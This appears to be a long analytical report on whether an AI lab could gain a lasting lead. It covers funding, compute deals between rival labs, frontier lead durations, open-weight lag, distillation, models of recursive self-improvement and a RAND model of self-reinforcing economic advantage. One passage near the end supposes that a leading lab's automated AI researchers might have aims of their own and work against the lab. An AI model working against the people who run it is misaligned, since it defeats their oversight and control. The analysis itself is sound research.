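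Safe Superintelligence has no products, so it depends on its investors' money. Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview that it had raised $3 billion. He argued that it was not as far behind its larger rivals as it seemed, because they spend much of their computing power on customers and much of their staff's time on products. But those rivals have since grown very quickly. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, so $3 billion would have paid for about three months of that spending.

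A lab that believed superintelligence was winner-take-all would therefore have good reason to sell products, since customers now pay for more research than Sutskever's investors had by then. Selling products is no evidence that a lab has stopped caring about superintelligence. Even Safe Superintelligence's investors may have other motives, since some may trust Sutskever or hope that a larger company will buy the lab.

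### Rivals that supply Anthropic

Google, Amazon and SpaceX all build models that compete with Claude, and all three sell Anthropic the computing power it needs to improve Claude.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and may invest up to $30 billion more, according to Huxiu. It has also agreed to supply at least $121.3 billion of computing power, mostly by 2033. Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through convertible notes in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 it bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, and it will supply at least $110 billion of computing power by 2036. SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, has agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic into 2029 for up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are delivered.

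If the first lab to automate its research can't be caught, these companies are selling a competitor what it most needs to beat them, and no ordinary profit would make up for coming second. In an ordinary market, the deals would be normal. Samsung, for example, sells Apple screens for phones that compete with its own, because it would rather earn something on an iPhone than nothing.

Companies that invest in rival labs may be hedging. Google, for example, cannot be sure that DeepMind will win, so it buys part of Anthropic and profits either way. This works well if the winner merely becomes a very rich company, but badly if the prize is decisive. Suppose, hypothetically, that the prize is worth $10 trillion, Google owns a tenth of Anthropic, and selling chips to Anthropic raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and lowers DeepMind's by the same amount. Google loses $100 billion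 in expected value and gets back $10 billion through its shares. To break even, it would need to make $90 billion in profit on a contract worth about $121 billion, which is an implausible margin. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, it would need only $9 billion, which it could plausibly make.

Even in a winner-take-all race, selling chips to Anthropic would make sense for Google if Anthropic could easily get them elsewhere, because refusing would lose Google the contract and hardly help DeepMind. Anthropic buys from many suppliers but has been short of chips throughout, so Google's refusal would probably have slowed it down. The sale would also make sense if it mainly hurt OpenAI, which Google may fear more. Amazon has a stronger reason to hedge than Google, because Amazon's own models have trailed the leaders and a share of Anthropic may be its best chance of owning part of the winner.

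An investor hedging against one lab winning a decisive prize should also want some control over that lab. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a class of non-voting shares belongs mainly to its "strategic business partners", and that its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Non-voting shares are reasonable to own in a company that will keep paying dividends and obeying courts, but they would give Google very little protection against a company that could refuse to do either.

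SpaceX is the hardest case to explain as hedging. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, the least computing power of the five labs that Epoch AI compared. Musk had told xAI's staff that they would win by adding chips faster than anyone else, but the company then began renting chips to Anthropic and Google. From early 2027, either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice. Musk could be renting out chips that xAI cannot yet use well while planning to reclaim them for a final sprint. Reclaiming them just as xAI's own research was speeding up would be much better evidence of a race than anything he has said.

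The deals also show that Anthropic depends on competitors that could slow its research by delivering late or charging more. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that these relationships create conflicts of interest and could affect its access to computing power. A lab in a winner-take-all race would try hard to escape this dependence. Anthropic has started to lease its own chips and install them in rented data centres, but few companies can supply chips in such quantities.

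OpenAI has been less willing to supply a rival. Cursor makes a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several labs. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November. OpenAI was prepared to lose a customer to avoid helping a competitor, as a lab in a race would be.

But OpenAI also sells its own programming tool, Codex, and had ordinary business reasons not to strengthen a competing one. Its models' answers could also have helped SpaceX train Grok. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it reduced another programming tool's access to its models after reports that OpenAI was going to buy that tool, Windsurf. OpenAI also proposed to leave Cursor connected for another eleven weeks, which would be surprising if it thought it was competing for control of the future.

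## How long a lead at the frontier lasts

Google risks little by selling chips to Anthropic as long as leads at the frontier are short. They have been so far, but their length depends on what one measures.

A lead in score is the difference between two models' results on the same tests. The lag is that difference measured in time. If the leader reached a level in March and a follower reaches it in July, the follower is four months behind. Market share is a company's portion of customer spending, and it can change independently of the other two, because a company with loyal customers can keep most of its sales for years after a rival builds a better model.

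### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model, and success on harder tests counts for more. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models held the top position between then and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The longest of these, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

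The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was, because many of the new leaders were OpenAI models replacing older OpenAI models. If we group the record-setting models in Epoch AI's later data by company, the lead changed hands only nine times.

| Company | Model that took the lead | Date | Time until another company passed it |
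|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 28 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
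| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | still ahead in early August |

OpenAI was therefore ahead for all but about six weeks of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. It kept its lead only by releasing one better model after another, and its rivals were never far behind, so its position was less secure than the total time ahead makes it look. Google passed GPT-5 after 103 days, and Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, and OpenAI's scored 1.2 points higher. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead was equal to about a month of progress.

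Some changes at the top are too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty in each score was several points. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds new tests. Its July analysis (announced in *The Epoch Brief*, 2026) put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly above Claude Fable 5, but its later data reverses their order. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically clear changes.

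By September the two leading labs were tied on a different ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on its index.

The other frontier labs had fallen further behind. In July 2026, the best models Google, Meta and xAI had released all scored about 154 or 155 on Epoch AI's index, a level OpenAI had passed in December 2025. Google had led that November, so a lab can go from first place to seven months behind in less than a year.

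### Models that anyone can download

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones is an average of daily gaps. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap is the time between those two dates.

This method favors the followers because it counts a model as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

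When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that relationship still holds, the 8-point gap means the leading closed model can do tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight model can.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model released in July 2026, has come closer. It scores 157, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5 and above every model that Google, Meta and xAI had released by then. OpenAI had passed that level in early March. However, a single release doesn't establish a trend, and Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests. These models tend to do worse on private tests.

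The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests of how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI gave each model five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats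 the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may get stuck by losing track of a long job rather than by lacking the skill.

In AISI's earlier tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI warns that the narrower gap may not last, because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 supports the warning. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

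It is unclear whether the overall gap between open-weight models and the frontier is growing or shrinking. Using other organizations' data, AISI has reported that open-weight models had been catching up for two years and were four to eight months behind. Epoch AI found that the lag had grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. A reader who had helped write a proposal for a European public AI lab told Garicano and Saa-Requejo that independent tests showed Chinese open models falling further behind, citing an American government test of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

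### How followers catch up

A follower knows that a method can work, so it can skip much of the leader's exploration. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that models became much better at mathematics and programming when they learned to reason at length before answering, but it kept the details private. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method. On Epoch AI's index, R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning models about four months after their release.

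Staff also carry methods between labs. If Aschenbrenner is right that someone could explain a leading model's main ideas in an hour, one departing engineer can undo months of secrecy. Meta's Llama 4 model of April 2025 was about seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. To catch up, Meta started a new laboratory that summer and recruited heavily from OpenAI and other competitors. The laboratory's first model, in April 2026, was less than five months behind, but by July Meta was seven months behind again. Meta also spent a great deal on chips, so it is unclear how much of its progress, if any, came from the hiring.

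The leading American labs can all buy or rent advanced chips, often from the same suppliers, so none can stop the others from running the experiments that a new idea requires. Chinese labs have much worse access because the United States restricts what they can buy. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet Anthropic estimates that the best Chinese models are "several months" or more behind the American ones.

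Anthropic thinks Chinese labs stay close to the frontier partly by getting around American export restrictions on chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because export law covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. Chinese labs may also stay close because following takes less computing power than leading, since a follower can skip many experiments that failed for the leader.

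Anthropic also blames distillation, in which a follower trains a model on a leading model's answers to a huge number of questions. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs do it to American models without permission, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the problem sound serious, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation lets Chinese labs skip the work of building their own training data.

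A follower that distills a leading model still needs chips to train on its answers, and it can copy only what that model can and will answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at browser attacks. If an American model refuses to write such attacks, a follower has no examples to train on, although K3's developers may also have had other priorities. A lab that stops selling its best model prevents others from distilling it at all.

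Followers would find it harder to catch up if models learned continuously from their users, which Evans said might change his mind about lasting leads. Epoch AI tested a related ability by having models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* reports little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. The test covered only whether a model can learn from its own attempts. A lab with a billion users might still learn a lot by training its next model on their conversations.

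### What a lead is worth to customers

The price of a given level of performance falls quickly once followers reach it. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, so actual bills could differ.

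Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare prices per token instead. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 charges $1.15 for a million tokens of output, and Claude Opus 4.6 charges $25. This comparison can mislead because customers want a finished job, and some models need more tokens than others to do it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as Claude Opus 4.5 per token but about a forty-fifth as much per solved task, probably because it used more tokens. GLM-5.2 cost less per task than its token price suggested.

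At the frontier, the price per task can rise. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost about 60 percent more per task. At $3.26 per task, it still cost less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score and cost $7.63. A business may pay more if it always buys the newest model, but it can get last winter's performance for a fraction of the earlier price.

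### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to find security flaws in their own software. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

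Mythos Preview is not among the record-setting models on Epoch AI's index, where Anthropic took the lead only in June, with Claude Fable 5. The index may therefore have missed about two months when Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic may not have been alone for long, since AISI found a comparably large jump in cyber ability in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also been using Mythos Preview internally before its partners received it, a period that an index of released models cannot measure.

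The effect on the lag is easy to calculate. Let the holding time be the period between finishing a model and releasing it. Then

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a rival finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. The public lag is two months, but the true lag is six. The public lag would be correct if both labs held their models back for the same time, and too long if the follower held its model back longer. This may already affect comparisons with China, because Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed.

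Labs also sell restricted versions of their models. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra without the finished product's safeguards to see how well it could attack software. On one test Astra scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers cannot use that ability when the safeguards block their requests, but OpenAI's own researchers may be able to. If so, a ranking based on what customers can do would understate the lead OpenAI has internally, which is the lead that matters most for the race argument.

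### A few companies at the top

Competing at the frontier is difficult even though leads are short. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a cost of $100 million would rise to about $8 billion in five years. They also write that Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up despite almost unlimited resources, which is consistent with both companies' positions on Epoch AI's index in July.

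New competitors would also have trouble getting chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis projection that AI chips will take 60 percent of the output of TSMC's most heavily used advanced process in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multiyear contracts for that capacity, and a newcomer could not quickly get similar ones. American private investors put $286 billion into AI in 2025, while Chinese investors put in $12.4 billion.

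A market can be highly concentrated and still have no single winner. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results, and they call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. If three labs each had 30 percent of sales and ten small ones had 1 percent each, the total would be 2,710, well above that threshold, even though no single lab dominated. If one lab did dominate, with 90 percent of sales, and ten others had 1 percent each, the total would be 8,110.

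The AI market looks more like the first example, at least at the top. Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly the same revenue by the autumn of 2026, if Axios's unnamed sources are right about OpenAI. Two companies of almost equal size can charge higher prices than a dozen competitors could, and they might find it easier to agree on a slowdown.

The short lags of 2023 to 2026 also depended on conditions that a leader could change by keeping its best model private or gaining control of scarce chips. If automated research made progress several times faster, even a four-month lag would mean a far larger gap in ability.

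## Whether automated AI research could make a lead permanent

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose AI ability on some measure doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind. The follower is then where the leader was L months ago, and the leader has doubled its ability L/D times since. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a lab with a four-month lead can complete tasks twice as long as its rival can. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month and the lead stays at four months, its tasks can be 16 times as long. Doubling every four months is close to the recent pace, provided that five points on Epoch AI's index still correspond to a doubling in task length.

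The formula assumes that both labs improve at the same rate and that the lag in months stays the same after research speeds up. A follower that takes longer to automate its research would fall further behind. One that hires the leader's engineers, or uses its own AI researchers to work out what the leader did, could catch up sooner.

A lab whose model can complete tasks 16 times as long as a rival's does not have 16 times the power. The size of the gap depends on the measure, since four doublings of task length correspond to only about 20 points on Epoch AI's index. A model that can finish a 16-hour job is worth little extra to a customer whose jobs all take 30 minutes. The leader also needs chips to run its better model and people willing to let it act.

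### When self-improvement speeds itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's intelligence explosion might never happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Researchers express this with a number called r. Software efficiency is the amount of ability a lab gets from a given quantity of computing power, so it doubles when the same result needs half as much. Cumulative research effort is all the work that has gone into the software so far. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If S is efficiency and E is cumulative effort, both measured relative to a starting level of 1, then

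S = E^r

If r is 2, doubling total effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the lab has to quadruple its total effort to double efficiency.

While people do the research, a high r doesn't make progress accelerate by itself, because better software doesn't create more people. Once AI does the research, a lab that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort per month rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That multiplier is below 1 if r is above 1, so the doublings speed up, and they slow down if r is below 1.

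Suppose the first doubling after automation takes six months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 15.5 years |

Now suppose a rival automates its research four months after the leader and follows the same path. If r is 1, the leader's software stays about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. If r is 0.5, the leader's software is 29 percent more efficient a year after the leader automates and only 15 percent more efficient after two years. If r is 2, it is about twice as efficient after a year, seven times after 18 months and more than 80 times after 20 months, although the rival is still four months behind.

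With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency soon after that, so some limit must stop the process first. *AI 2027* predicts that one kind of progress will level off after five to ten halvings of cost. If such a ceiling exists, the rival reaches it four months after the leader and the gap in software closes again. A high r can therefore produce an enormous lead that doesn't last, unless the leader uses those months to secure something else, such as more chips.

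Estimates of r are uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared how quickly software had improved with how quickly the number of researchers had grown. It drew on one analysis which found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running models of equal ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

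Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of human researchers. But labs were also giving those researchers far more chips, which may account for some of the progress. Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms outside AI and found that close to half of the algorithm families had seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades. Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as well as people. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes r about 1, at the boundary.

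Even with r below 1, automation could still make research much faster. Eth and Davidson expect that a lab with fully automated research could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. That would cause a one-time increase in the speed of progress, and r would determine whether the speed then kept rising.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The calculation above assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. But researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. If a lab replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million automated ones but had chips for 100 experiments a week, it could still run only 100, though it might choose them better.

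Epoch AI objected, in a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that faster software progress may last only until a lab runs short of computing power. This would happen if experiments and insight are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both, but noted that such dependence is common elsewhere in the economy.

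In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and software progress can accelerate as long as r is above 1. If it is below 1, the available chips limit research effort, however many AI researchers a lab runs. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

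"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. Each 1 percent fall in the relative price went with a rise of 2.58 percent in computing per employee. This elasticity of substitution implies that chips and researchers can easily replace each other.

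The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model. Chips had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that each experiment of that size cost more than before. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

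Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every lab's research computing was one-third of its training computing in every year. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that if the true ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the second. Their headcounts also included sales and operations staff.

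Eth and Davidson think labs could work around the shortage, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A lab that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many experiments of a given size on the same chips. A related objection is that training each new generation of models takes months, but they argue that more efficient methods would shorten the training runs too.

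That reply works only if experiments of a given size stay informative. Suppose a lab has chips for ten experiments at the scale of its best model and then doubles its efficiency. It could run 20 at the old scale. But if it also uses the better software to build a model twice as large in effective terms, it can still run only ten at the new scale. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation assumes that labs must keep experimenting at the scale of their best models. They would not have to if automated researchers became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

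The evidence suggests that small experiments may not be enough for a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements therefore help only in large models, and an automated lab with a fixed stock of chips could discover methods it couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an explanation more favorable to a software explosion, which is that labs knew they would soon have more chips and so may have looked for methods that suit large models. They might find different methods if their supply of chips stopped growing.

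People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the chip shortage aside and models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency lets a lab run more AI workers on the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share that still needs people. If a tenth of a project still needs human work at the old speed, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole project only ten times as fast. Greater capability that cut the human share to a twentieth would raise the limit to twenty times.

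If chips are the main constraint, the lab with the most chips should have the lasting lead, and better software alone would not make a lab impossible to catch. The labs mostly buy chips from the same suppliers, so a lasting lead would depend on whether the leader can earn enough from its better models to outspend everyone else.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how an early lead in AGI could grow through income as well as through research. It tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in technology (how good their AI systems are), deployment (how much work those systems do across the economy) and hardware (such as chips, data centres and power). When investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in other capital.

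These gaps affect one another. Better AI is easier to deploy, and wide deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Both raise the leader's income. The leader spends part of that income on more hardware, which allows more deployment. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology and builds its own data centres, which tends to close the gaps.

Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale. After any initial head start has faded, and if there is enough hardware, a simplified version of the model is

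dx/dt = a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + b·z

Here a and b describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if gaps shrink through imitation, and a value of −0.14 for a would close half the technology gap in about five years. β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The two economies converge if

a + b < 0 and a × b > β × ρ

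The first condition means the gaps, taken together, tend to shrink on their own. The second means they shrink fast enough to overcome the feedback between technology and deployment. If a and b are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.1, then a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.01, so the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gaps keep widening. Sytsma uses these last values to illustrate a "development flywheel", in which the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks to the follower quite quickly.

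In an intelligence explosion, a is positive, meaning that a technology gap makes itself larger. Sytsma always assumes that b is negative, so a × b is also negative and the second condition fails. An explosion in one economy is therefore always enough to make the gaps diverge in this version of the model, though the flywheel can also make them diverge without one.

Leaders can also run short of hardware, which limits how much AI they can deploy and learn from. This slows the flywheel but can give the leader a different advantage. If c is the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own and μ is how strongly extra income increases it, the leader can still pull away when

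β × μ > a × (c + μ)

With a and c at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The leader uses its income to buy data centres faster than the follower can, so the shortage that first slowed the leader later helps it stay ahead.

Slow investment delays the effect on income but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, and deploying it doubles the leader's effective workforce. With fast investment, the leader's income is four times the follower's. With slow investment, the ratio starts at about 2.6 and approaches four as capital builds up.

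Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these feedbacks, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The results with fast investment after 20 years were:

| Head start | Economies converging | Gap widening, but under 100-fold | Income gap of at least 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
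| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the economies converged, which depended instead on the strength of the feedbacks. In the simulations where the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

In Sytsma's model, a 100-fold gap can open without an intelligence explosion, but few did. Across all the simulations, 2,024 reached a gap that large, and 1,942 of these included an explosion. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel drove two. The flywheel drove so few partly because leaders that started with it soon ran short of hardware, and reinvestment then took over.

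These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew a at random from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 percent of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion. The upper limit also rests on a guess that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would not reach the follower. The simulations can't settle this debate, because the two sides disagree about how much of that progress would leak.

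The lead also grows more slowly in the model than in the race that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe. Even with an explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower, which gave the follower time to respond. In one test, the follower restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without an explosion, but in only about 12 percent of cases with one.

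Sytsma models economies, so the results may not fully apply to AI labs. A country that falls behind has less income to invest, but a lab that falls behind can raise money from investors anywhere, and Google and Meta can use their advertising revenue. Engineers also move between American labs more easily than technology moves between rival countries. Both differences help followers. But a lab can use a new model in its own research immediately, while an economy must wait for thousands of businesses to adopt it.

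The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can deploy it reliably. It leaves out misuse and loss of control, including the possibility that the leader's AI has aims of its own. A lab could be far ahead by the model's measure and still be unable to benefit because its automated researchers were working against it.

Imitation may also get cheaper. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after someone demonstrates it, as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. This helps followers reach the leader's old level, but it closes the gap only if they advance faster than the leader.

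### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research is led by Claude rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the number is not an independent measurement.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude had finished its 26 percent instantly and people had done the rest one step at a time at their old speed, the research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. But Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress.

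OpenAI's "research intern" is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can save researchers a lot of time, but it couldn't keep a research programme going by itself.

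Cunningham and colleagues report other measures that show AI doing more of the work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 percent or less.

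Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI research could now keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. This requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

r × (how much better AI raises research effort) × (how much better software improves AI)

They set r at 1. For the last term, they used Epoch AI's index and found that a 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. With those values, research would accelerate by itself if every extra point on the index made the lab's research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

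The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

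The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. If the true gain at Anthropic was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 percent. The gain for research as a whole is also smaller than the gain in engineers' productivity, because research depends on chips as well as labour.

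The result is sensitive to r, however. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual improvement in software efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency improves tenfold while research inputs triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, below their estimate of the current gain. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, given the surge in computing that OpenAI reports for its coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation makes it likely that AI research was not yet accelerating by itself in 2026, but it leaves little margin for error.

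Cunningham and colleagues also think each extra point is becoming more valuable. In their view, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. A lab could therefore cross the threshold without any change in r. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters a related question, how likely the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) was to triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put it at 8 percent.

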